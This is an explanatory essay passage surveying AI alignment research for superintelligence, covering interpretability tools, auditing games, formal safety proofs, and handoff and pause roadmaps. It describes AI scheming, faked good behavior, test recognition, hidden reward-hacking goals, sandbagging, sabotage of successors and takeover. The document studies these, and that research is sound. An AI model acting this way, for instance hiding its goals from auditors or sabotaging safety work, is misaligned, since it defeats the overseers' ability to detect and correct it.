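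Later work found conditions in which the method works less well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are closer in size, which favors small stages over one large leap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on images that differed from those their teachers had learned from, for example through distortion. The student did worse than its weak teacher in 11 of 19 cases. A superintelligent system would regularly face situations unlike any its human teachers had known.

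These experiments also measure a ceiling by training a comparison model on correct answers, which nobody would have for superintelligence. Weak-to-strong generalization addresses a helper's strength more than its honesty, because the experiments assume a student that is trying to learn. A scheming student could work out what its teacher wanted and supply it for as long as that was useful.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

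In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem of making a powerful AI trustworthy into four steps. He calls a situation safe if the AI could not successfully go rogue in it, and dangerous if it could.

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions in safe situations, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure it is not faking this good behavior to mislead people about what it would do in dangerous situations.
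3. Study how its behavior carries over from one safe situation to another, until there is good reason to be confident that it will carry over to the dangerous ones it will actually face.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those dangerous situations.

Carlsmith says this is not a solution, and he is unsure whether it counts as a plan. He thinks the first three steps will take major scientific progress. The fourth seems easier to him, because sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

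The central difficulty is what Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes." A developer can test how an AI behaves when failure is harmless, but cannot safely test whether it would refuse a real opportunity to take control, because if the AI accepts, there may be no second attempt. People can sometimes predict how someone would behave in a situation they have never observed. For example, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although his friend has never had one.

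Scalable oversight belongs to the first step. Debate, chains of overseers and weak teachers could help people judge behavior they don't fully understand, but Carlsmith considers it an open question how far these methods can go. He has some hope that oversight mistakes would be survivable, since an AI that learns to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

Carlsmith is more worried about the second step, because an AI that fakes good behavior is deliberately hiding the evidence people need. One idea is to give it a fake opportunity to go rogue, but a very capable AI might recognize the test. Even when a test catches a scheming AI, retraining it until the test finds nothing may only teach it to hide better. Carlsmith thinks it is less risky to keep the test out of training and use it only as a final check.

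The third step assumes that the AI is not trying to mislead anyone, which makes the problem much easier. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developer trains it never to press the button, but cannot observe how it behaves with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. The developer can still leave fans of several other teams out of training, then test the AI with them. If the AI never presses the button in these tests, it probably won't press it with Dolphins fans either.

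The confidence such tests justify depends on how many kinds of change the developer has tried. Suppose an AI behaves well through 20 changes of situation, with a million tests in each. The developer has plenty of evidence about those 20 situations but only 20 examples of a change going well. Even if the move to a dangerous situation were a typical change, 20 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The move may also be atypical, because real power could affect an AI's behavior in ways that no harmless test reproduces.

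As AI becomes more capable, developers can also test it safely in fewer situations. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length. The roadmaps expect control to fail at this point, and developers would also lose much of the evidence they need for alignment.

Carlsmith suggests ways to make each leap smaller. Developers should avoid making an AI more capable at the same time as they give it dangerous opportunities, because new abilities are likely to change its behavior in less predictable ways. Each generation of AI also only has to be safe itself and help people get the next one right, so no single AI has to remain trustworthy all the way from human level to superintelligence. This resembles Engels and colleagues' chain of overseers, and it has the same weakness if one generation is scheming.

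If the first two steps succeed, people will have AI that honestly follows instructions in safe situations, and they can use it to work on the third step. Such an AI would be close to the honest helper that a control safety case for superintelligence would need. But Carlsmith doubts that observing behavior will be enough to rule out scheming in an advanced AI that understands its situation, so he looks to methods that show what the AI is thinking.

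## Candidate breakthrough: reading a model's reasoning or proving it safe

No red team can bound what a superintelligent model could do, because the team has to think of the attacks the model might use. Either of two breakthroughs would avoid this problem. Someone who could reliably read the model's intentions could detect a plan to steal data even if the method was unfamiliar. A mathematical proof that a system will stay within safe limits would also cover attacks that nobody has imagined.

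### Getting a model to report what it knows

Reading an AI's intentions is part of the larger problem of getting it to report what it knows, including things people cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other defenses, while people watch through cameras. Its developers want it to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there. But as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest I am* explains, a robber or the AI itself might tamper with the cameras. The developers can reward only answers that match what they see, and two very different kinds of AI would earn that reward.

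| What happens | What the cameras show | Answer from an AI that reports what it knows | Answer from an AI that predicts what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber takes it | Empty vault | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the cameras | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The two AIs differ only in the last case, where the developers most need an honest answer and are least able to reward one. ARC reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for each training strategy it had thought of, it could find a case where the strategy would fail. It did not know whether such cases would come up in practice.

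Mistakes in the developers' feedback make the problem worse. Suppose they train an AI on 1,000 questions and misjudge 20 of them in a predictable way. An honest AI that knows every answer earns 980 points, while one that predicts the developers' judgments earns 1,000. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn, any AI that reliably earns the highest reward will predict its evaluator.

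If the developers remove those 20 questions, both AIs earn all 980 points, so training favors neither. Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers this situation. If the evaluator would make a mistake anywhere outside training, no training strategy that depends only on an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct.

Training might still happen to produce an honest AI, for instance because reporting one's own beliefs takes less work than modeling somebody else's. But the developers could not confirm its honesty from its answers. The proof also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. ARC considered the core difficulty to be translating between an AI's picture of the world and a human's, and a superintelligent AI might have no concept that corresponds neatly to "the diamond."

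*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make honest answers more likely. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, using evaluators of varying quality. In use, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model then has to extend the pattern beyond any evaluator in its training. It might answer honestly, or it might learn to say only what a slightly better-informed person would believe.

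The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes early experiments with models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Even in those contexts, researchers found traces of the right answers inside the models. Such a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes mistakes on different questions. If people and the method are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time.

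### What researchers can read inside a model

As a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold the intermediate results of its computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods researchers have for interpreting them.

| Method | What researchers get | Main weakness |
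|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property chosen in advance, such as deception | Researchers need to know what they are looking for |
| Logit lens | A list of words the model is leaning toward partway through its computation | Single words reveal little about a plan |
| Sparse autoencoder | A mix of "features" from a learned dictionary, which people or other models then label | The dictionary may lack the important concept |
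| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about the activations | The wording of the question may prompt a plausible guess |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description in English | Descriptions often include invented details |

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

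To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behavior, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it." The NLA's description indicated that the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit." They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description, using "mouse" in place of "rabbit," then turned the edited description back into an activation and inserted the change into the model. This worked about half the time, and the model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house."

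NLAs can also pick up suspicions that a model does not mention. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude opportunities to take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA's descriptions suggested Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote this. On a popular set of coding problems the figure was 26%, but it was under 1% in a sample of real conversations.

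Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers looked for indirect confirmation. The model's measured suspicion that it was being tested generally fell when they made tests more realistic, and rose when they pushed its activations toward the idea of being tested. But in a test involving blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response, and the NLA missed the suspicion even right next to the passage that mentioned it.

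Accurate reconstruction is also a weaker standard than accurate explanation, which a developer needs for a safety case. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. The phrase "the man with the red umbrella" may be enough to find someone in a crowd, but it doesn't explain why he is there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism in its title.

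NLAs are too slow to read everything a model does, since they write around 500 tokens, or word fragments, about each activation. Probes need much less computation. The interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). A developer could run probes all the time and use an NLA to investigate whatever the probes flagged. Anthropic also has a newer technique, the J-lens, which grew out of an analogy between some of Claude's internal computations and one prominent model of conscious thought (Bergmann, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, 2026).

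The field has meanwhile lowered its ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes other ways of monitoring models more urgent. The new priorities make sense for models already in use. But a safety case for superintelligence would need to show that the model has no bad goals, and a partial understanding can reveal a bad goal but can't rule out others.

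### Searching for planted goals

Researchers test these methods in auditing games, in which one team plants a goal or habit in a model and auditors look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking.

Anthropic later gave AI auditors a similar task. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide why it did so. An auditor succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and auditors with other tools succeeded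 less than 3% of the time.

An auditor that wins 12% of the time has a 92% chance of winning at least once in 20 independent attempts. However, a developer would have to recognize the two or three correct reports among the 20, and attempts that share a blind spot are not independent. The result also depended on which stage of the model's computation the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a later stage often mentioned individual biases but did not reveal the motive behind them.

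AuditBench covers many more models, 56 in all. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. Using conversation alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used another AI to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

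Tools that read activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on the hardest. Average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in how they were trained. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents a model that goes wrong by itself.

Good evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for ordinary flattery even though a tool's summaries described it directly. A technique meant to make models more honest hurt the audit, because models often confessed to faults they did not have, and these confessions sent the auditor after false leads.

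*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that human auditors in a UK AISI game classified only one of five models correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, still slightly worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Nobody could write that answer for a task beyond human ability. The game involved few models and one team of auditors, so its results don't reliably show how often such methods fail.

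### What would count as success on a smarter model

In the earlier example, a developer needed to reduce the chance that its model would attempt serious harm from 10% to 0.1%. Suppose its method for reading intentions wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the method clears the model, the chance of a harmful goal falls to 0.1% only if the method misses fewer than about 0.9% of models that have one. To establish that miss rate with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test the method on about 350 models with planted goals and find every goal. The best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of attempts.

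Even a perfect record would apply only to planted goals. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small, readable part of a model, so behaviors that develop more gradually may be harder to find. Researchers therefore also need to test their methods on problems nobody planted. Anthropic has one encouraging example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But people already knew something was wrong before they looked, and they would not have that warning with a well-hidden goal.

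Researchers can simulate the problem of auditing a smarter model by using auditors much weaker than the models they audit. If a method worked equally well as the gap in ability widened, that would be some reason to expect it to work on a superintelligent model. If its success rate fell steadily, the developer would know roughly when to stop relying on it.

Researchers can also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for knowledge that a model has but can't or won't state. In one test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a small model reads English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The researchers know each writer's native language and test whether an NLA can recover it from the model's activations. They also ask the model directly in 32 different ways to check that the knowledge is hidden.

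Another good test is to use the method to predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. People can check the prediction even if they could not have followed the model's reasoning. They cannot safely check a prediction about a real opportunity to take control, so they would have to rely on a long record of correct predictions in less dangerous situations. That record would have to come from models not trained to satisfy the method, because Google's accident with written reasoning suggests that such training could hide the evidence of a problem without removing it.

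### What a proof of safety consists of

A proof of safety would not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states what must or must not happen. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification or provides a comparable guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

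Imagine an AI that manages a town's water supply. Each hour, a fifth of the chlorine in the water breaks down and the AI adds a new dose. In milligrams per liter, the world model is

Chlorine next hour = 0.8 × chlorine now + dose

The specification requires the level to stay above 0.5 to keep the water free of germs and below 4 to keep it safe to drink. A gate between the AI and the pumps allows only doses from 0.1 to 0.8.

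If the level is no higher than 4 now, it will be no higher than 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 = 4 in an hour. If it is at least 0.5 now, it will be at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. A level that starts within the limits therefore stays there forever. This is true for every dose the gate allows, so it doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence or goals.

The AI also chooses which of two rivers to draw from, and it picks the cheaper one. That river's water is more corrosive and dissolves lead from the old pipes in people's homes. The lead poisons children even though chlorine stays between 0.5 and 4, as the proof guarantees. The proof contains no mistake, but the people who wrote it forgot to include lead.

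The town could add a limit on lead to the specification and extend the world model to include the pipes. A new proof would then cover every way the AI might raise the level of lead, including ways no engineer had thought of. This is an advantage over a red team, which has to find those ways one at a time. But people would still have to think of each kind of harm, such as lead, and add it to the specification.

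### How much of the world a proof has to describe

The world model can also be wrong. On a hot day, 40% of the chlorine might break down in an hour, and the level could fall to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Engineers can protect against this by assuming that anywhere from 10% to 40% might break down. This cautious assumption makes the guarantee more reliable, but the gate would then have to limit doses to between 0.2 and 0.4, less than a third of the original range, which leaves the AI less room to be useful.

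Critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world well enough for this to work outside simple settings. Chlorine in a tank is far easier to model than a city or a human mind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions but acknowledges that sound models of physical laws remain hard to build. It also notes that only some knowledge can be turned into verified code. A physicist could typically program a way to steer a rocket, but not the image processing they use to recognize their mother.

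*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, with cautious assumptions where the details are uncertain. For example, engineers can prove that chlorine stays within limits without modeling the town's politics.

This is a good reply when an AI can affect the world only through a few known channels, such as the pumps. It is much less convincing when the AI advises a government or talks to millions of people, because the effects then depend on how people respond. Truly cautious assumptions about what a superintelligent AI could persuade people to do would rule out most of its useful work.

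In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests checking during use whether observations still fit the world model. In the town, a sensor could show that chlorine was breaking down faster than the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller could take over. This would catch an error in the chlorine model, but no one would notice the lead unless they had thought to measure it.

### From proving AI safe to proving software correct

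Ammann runs Safeguarded AI, a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The program's first director, David Dalrymple, also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In 2024 the program set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers," which correspond to the gate in the water example.

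In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialized AI for writing the proofs. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialized AI into tools for modeling and proof. By May 2026 Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and had turned the program toward making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

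ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In an earlier American defense program, verified software withstood sustained attacks by a red team, including on a helicopter with a crew.

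Much of this would help with control, because AI agents are confined by software. A proof could rule out whole classes of flaws in that software that a superhuman hacker might otherwise find. But proving that the confinement is sound is a much smaller task than proving that an AI is safe to let out. Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so the program, which ends in late 2027, still depends partly on alignment.

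### Checking a proof and choosing what to prove

Progress in mathematics has removed one practical obstacle. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than five years without sleep to read it. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks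 that confirmed both versions.

To accept the result, people only had to trust Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks the steps, and not Claude. This matters for the problem of the dishonest helper. People may deploy an unsafe model if an AI on a red team hides its best attack, but if an AI hides a proof, they have no proof and can wait. They could therefore accept work from a possibly scheming helper far more capable than they are, as long as they asked for something a kernel could check.

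They would also have to know what to ask for. Mathematicians know this for the Riemann hypothesis, which they can state precisely but have not yet proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's library. Other mathematicians can reuse the library's definitions and results, so formal work becomes easier as the library grows, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

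The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the formal statement as a translation that a person has to read. A Lean command can reveal extra assumptions hidden in a proof, but not a mistranslation.

For safety, most of the work is translating what we want into a formal statement. A proof about the chlorine in a town's water could be 17 million lines long and formally perfect without showing that the water is free of lead. Nobody has written a formal statement of "this AI will not cause serious harm" that others could accept the way mathematicians accept the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, and ARIA funds research on how to combine their preferences.

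Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. She wants tools that point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions to help them do this. But a scheming AI that helped write the specification could leave out the harm it planned to cause, and the kernel would still approve the proof.

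## Handing safety work to AI, or stopping, before control fails

A developer cannot count on any of these breakthroughs arriving before its models become too capable to control. Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with this. One is to have AI do the missing safety research while people can still control it, then let AI systems manage the development and alignment of their successors, a step called *handoff*. The other is to stop building more capable AI before control fails and wait until somebody knows how to go further.

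### A roadmap for a company in a hurry

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is mainly about an international agreement, which the group calls Plan A. One of its supplements is an alignment roadmap that sets out Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's ideas, largely about what a company should do without such an agreement. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes.

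Greenblatt and Larsen concentrate on a situation they call Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. The company's leaders will make sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean toward going ahead even when the risk is large. Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI taking over is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

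| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | Models are too weak to pose major existential risks themselves, and the company gets its safety methods ready |
| Mitigation | AI speeds up the labor in AI research about threefold | The company guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as it can out of its AI |
| Pause | AI is capable enough for a handoff | The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy |
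| After handoff | The company lets AI take over | AI systems align their successors, make the strategic decisions and deal with rivals |

The threefold speedup refers to labor, so progress itself may not triple. The second phase can also begin when AI can do virtually all of what a fairly senior research engineer's job involved in early 2025.

In the mitigation phase, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that an AI will secretly corrupt the models it helps to train. They reason that whoever shapes the goals of later, far more powerful systems will shape the future, so a misaligned AI has more to gain from corrupting its successors than from any immediate attack. They rank sabotage of safety research second and political influence inside the company third. Escape ranks fourth because most of the computing power an AI would want is already inside the leading company.

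The company shouldn't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AI needs some time after the handoff before rivals catch up. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways the AI might then prevent someone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. It could give rivals an alignment method cheap enough for them to adopt, stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage their projects. Sabotage could extend to the leading company taking over the world, which few people outside the company would consider a success.

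### Min-H and Max-C

The timing of the pause depends on two capability levels. *Min-H*, or minimum handoff, is the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. An AI at this level can automate AI research and continuing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. It may still be untrustworthy, because Min-H describes only what the AI can do. *Max-C*, or maximum controllable, is the highest capability at which control still works. Above it, either the AI can get past the safeguards or the safeguards are too burdensome for the work they allow.

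Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H, though they aren't certain. That would leave a range in which AI is capable enough to take over the safety work and people can still control it. They advise the company to pause at the bottom of this range, use the controlled AI to make itself trustworthy, and hand the safety work over to it once that succeeds. Pausing sooner would mean less help from the AI. Raising its capability further would add risk and probably yield little extra research, because people would have to hold a smarter AI back until they understood its results well enough to check them.

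A company that had given up on handoff might still continue toward Max-C if it needed stronger AI for another way out. One possibility is whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer so that human minds can work at AI speed. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which is longer than a company with a lead of a few months would have.

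If Max-C lies below Min-H, the company will lose control before its AI is capable enough for a handoff, and will have to cross the gap relying on the AI not to be scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company in a close race would probably reduce the overall risk by accepting some danger early and saving its time for Min-H, rather than stopping at Max-C.

For example, suppose a company can pause for up to six months, and AI makes safety research three times as fast at Max-C and six times as fast at Min-H. Research before the crossing makes the crossing safer, but research after it does more to help the handoff succeed.

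| Where the company pauses | Safety research done | AI takes over during the crossing | Handoff fails after a safe crossing | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months at Max-C | 18 months' worth | 4% | 35% | 38% |
| Six months at Min-H | 36 months' worth | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Five years at each | 45 years' worth | 1% | 5% | 6% |

With only six months, crossing first is slightly better than pausing at Max-C, but pausing would be better if the immediate crossing carried a risk above about 17%. Either choice leaves a risk of about one in three. Having ten years instead of six months matters far more than where those six months are spent.

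A company may also not know which level it has reached. Larsen's rough 80% range for the speedup in AI research at Min-H is 5-fold to 100-fold, which is too wide to serve as a threshold. Max-C is no easier to identify, because a developer would need to know when its red team was no longer good enough. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to pass both levels without deliberately deciding to. People would stay nominally in charge, but AI would work too fast for them to follow, and the handoff would happen without anyone checking that the AI was ready.

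### The case for deferring early

In February 2026, Greenblatt argued for an early handoff in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI do virtually all the work of building and aligning its successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks people who plan to defer should do so when AI is only slightly more capable than the minimum required.

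He argues that a less capable AI is less likely to be scheming, easier to oversee on any given task, and less able to seize power if something goes wrong. He adds that an AI no cleverer than the best human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as they do, so people would gain little by waiting for a cleverer one.

Greenblatt hopes that the first AI to take over safety work would be in a *basin of good deference*, meaning that it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. It wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned, because each generation would correct some of the faults it inherited. An AI outside the basin would pass on its faults or add to them.

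Suppose we could give every AI a fault score, and each generation's score were the previous generation's score squared, then divided by 20. Scores below 20 would shrink with each generation, and scores above 20 would grow.

| First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16.2 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 22 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 |

The two AIs start out almost alike, and a test with an error of three points couldn't reliably tell them apart. The formula is made up, and nobody has measured where the real boundary lies. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it would be to enter.

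Even an AI inside the basin would need to spend extra effort to stay there. Greenblatt calls this effort a tax and measures it against the effort spent on making AI more capable. If rapid progress would otherwise take three months, a tax of a third would add one month and a tax of 100% would add three. An AI with a one-month lead would have time for the first but not the second, unless it found a way to slow its rivals. Greenblatt puts the chance of success above 90% if the initial handoff goes well and the AI has a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

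That figure covers only what happens after a good start. Greenblatt mostly assumes that someone has separately ensured the AI isn't scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty. He also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. The post is therefore about what to do when time has nearly run out.

### How much AI speeds up safety research

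AI will probably help safety researchers less than it helps the people making AI more capable. Safety questions are more confused, and the answers are harder to check. One of Greenblatt's estimates uses the formula

Speedup in safety research = (speedup in AI research)^0.6

When AI makes the labor in capability research 3 times as fast, safety research is about 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times, which the roadmap associates with superhuman coding, safety research is about 5 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that safety research would be about 3 times as fast on average between these two stages.

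If he is right, AI help alone won't let safety work catch up, so a company has to move people and computing power from capability work to safety work. That shift is the main purpose of the pause. But the exponent is a guess, and a method that made safety research easier to check could raise it.

Experiments give some idea of what AI can already contribute. With its best tool, the AI auditor in AuditBench succeeded in more than half of its investigations, and a company could run many such audits at once. But researchers could score the auditor only because they had planted the behaviors it was looking for. OpenAI's research agents still often needed a person to step in on tasks that took several hours.

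Those results support what Greenblatt calls partial deference, in which AI does the jobs it has shown it can do and people do the rest. They provide little evidence about a full handoff, which would depend on long-term judgment that nobody can score quickly.

### Research that only looks right

One of the main objections to handoff comes from the difficulty of checking the AI's work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that controlling early AI may miss the main danger. He thinks the first AI able to do alignment research is less likely to seize power itself than to give people a flawed solution that looks right, which they would then use on a much more powerful system.

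Suppose an honest AI produces 1,000 research results, of which 50 are subtly wrong, and human reviewers catch 40 of the mistakes. About 1% of the remaining results are wrong. If a safety argument needs 20 of them, each picked independently, it has about a 19% chance of including at least one mistake. Restricting the AI's access wouldn't lower this figure, because the AI isn't attacking anyone.

Greenblatt and Larsen share much of this worry. They note that training makes models good at whatever developers can measure, and that models are already good at producing philosophy that sounds valid but isn't. They suggest practicing on questions whose answers are hard for the AI to check but which people can check afterward. An AI could try to rediscover unpublished research, or recommend a strategy using only what people knew in 2005, and people would compare its answer with the known one. It could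 also design a rocket without test flights, which people would then launch to see if the design works.

The hope is that good judgment on such questions carries over to alignment. It may not, because a failed alignment theory, unlike a failed rocket, may look fine until the AI is powerful enough for the failure to matter. The training could also speed up AI progress in general, as Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge. Their plan treats the quality of AI research as a separate problem from control, so Wentworth's objection is a stronger argument against putting most safety effort into control than against using control at all. People would still need control to get work safely out of an AI they didn't yet trust.

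A scheming AI helper would be worse than a careless one, because it could put its mistakes where reviewers were least likely to look. Greenblatt and Larsen's main answer is to study "misalignment analogies," models that resemble schemers in some useful way. Researchers might catch a model that really is scheming, train one to behave as a schemer would, or study a model whose behavior merely has a similar structure. A method that works on all of these has a better chance of working on an undetected schemer. Real schemers would be the most informative to study, but they would try not to be caught, and a model trained to imitate them may be quite different.

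If a company catches its AI scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen advise it to reconsider everything the model is doing, tell the public, and keep records that skeptical outsiders can verify. They hope such evidence would persuade governments to slow AI down. But they also want to prepare for the possibility that companies will repeatedly catch misaligned behavior and keep using models that are probably scheming. Planning for that may be prudent, but having a plan would not be a good reason for a company to keep using such models.

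Others object to letting AI take charge even if the technical plan works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies and their leaders have nothing better to offer, though they know people don't want this. Every alternative he knows of is at least as "doomed or cursed" as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

### Stopping below the limit

AI 2040's Plan A postpones the handoff by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which the project says would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Companies in several countries then advance slowly together and make their AI research public.

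Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how the capability limits work. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people. The AI works inside heavily guarded data centers while AI from other companies and countries monitors it, and people investigate anything suspicious. The argument for safety rests mainly on control, which the plan's supporters expect to work at this level but not for superintelligence.

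In the roadmap's terms, Plan A is a long pause at a level meant to be above Min-H and below Max-C, during which a huge number of AI workers would work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten puts the pause at about ten years, although its own dates leave closer to five. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons and continue to make ordinary policy themselves. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterward, but the AI could take until 2100 if it needed to.

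Neither country would have to trust the other. Inspectors would track advanced chips from the few factories that make them and move them to data centers that both sides can monitor. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Each side could also destroy much of the other's newer computing power if the agreement collapsed.

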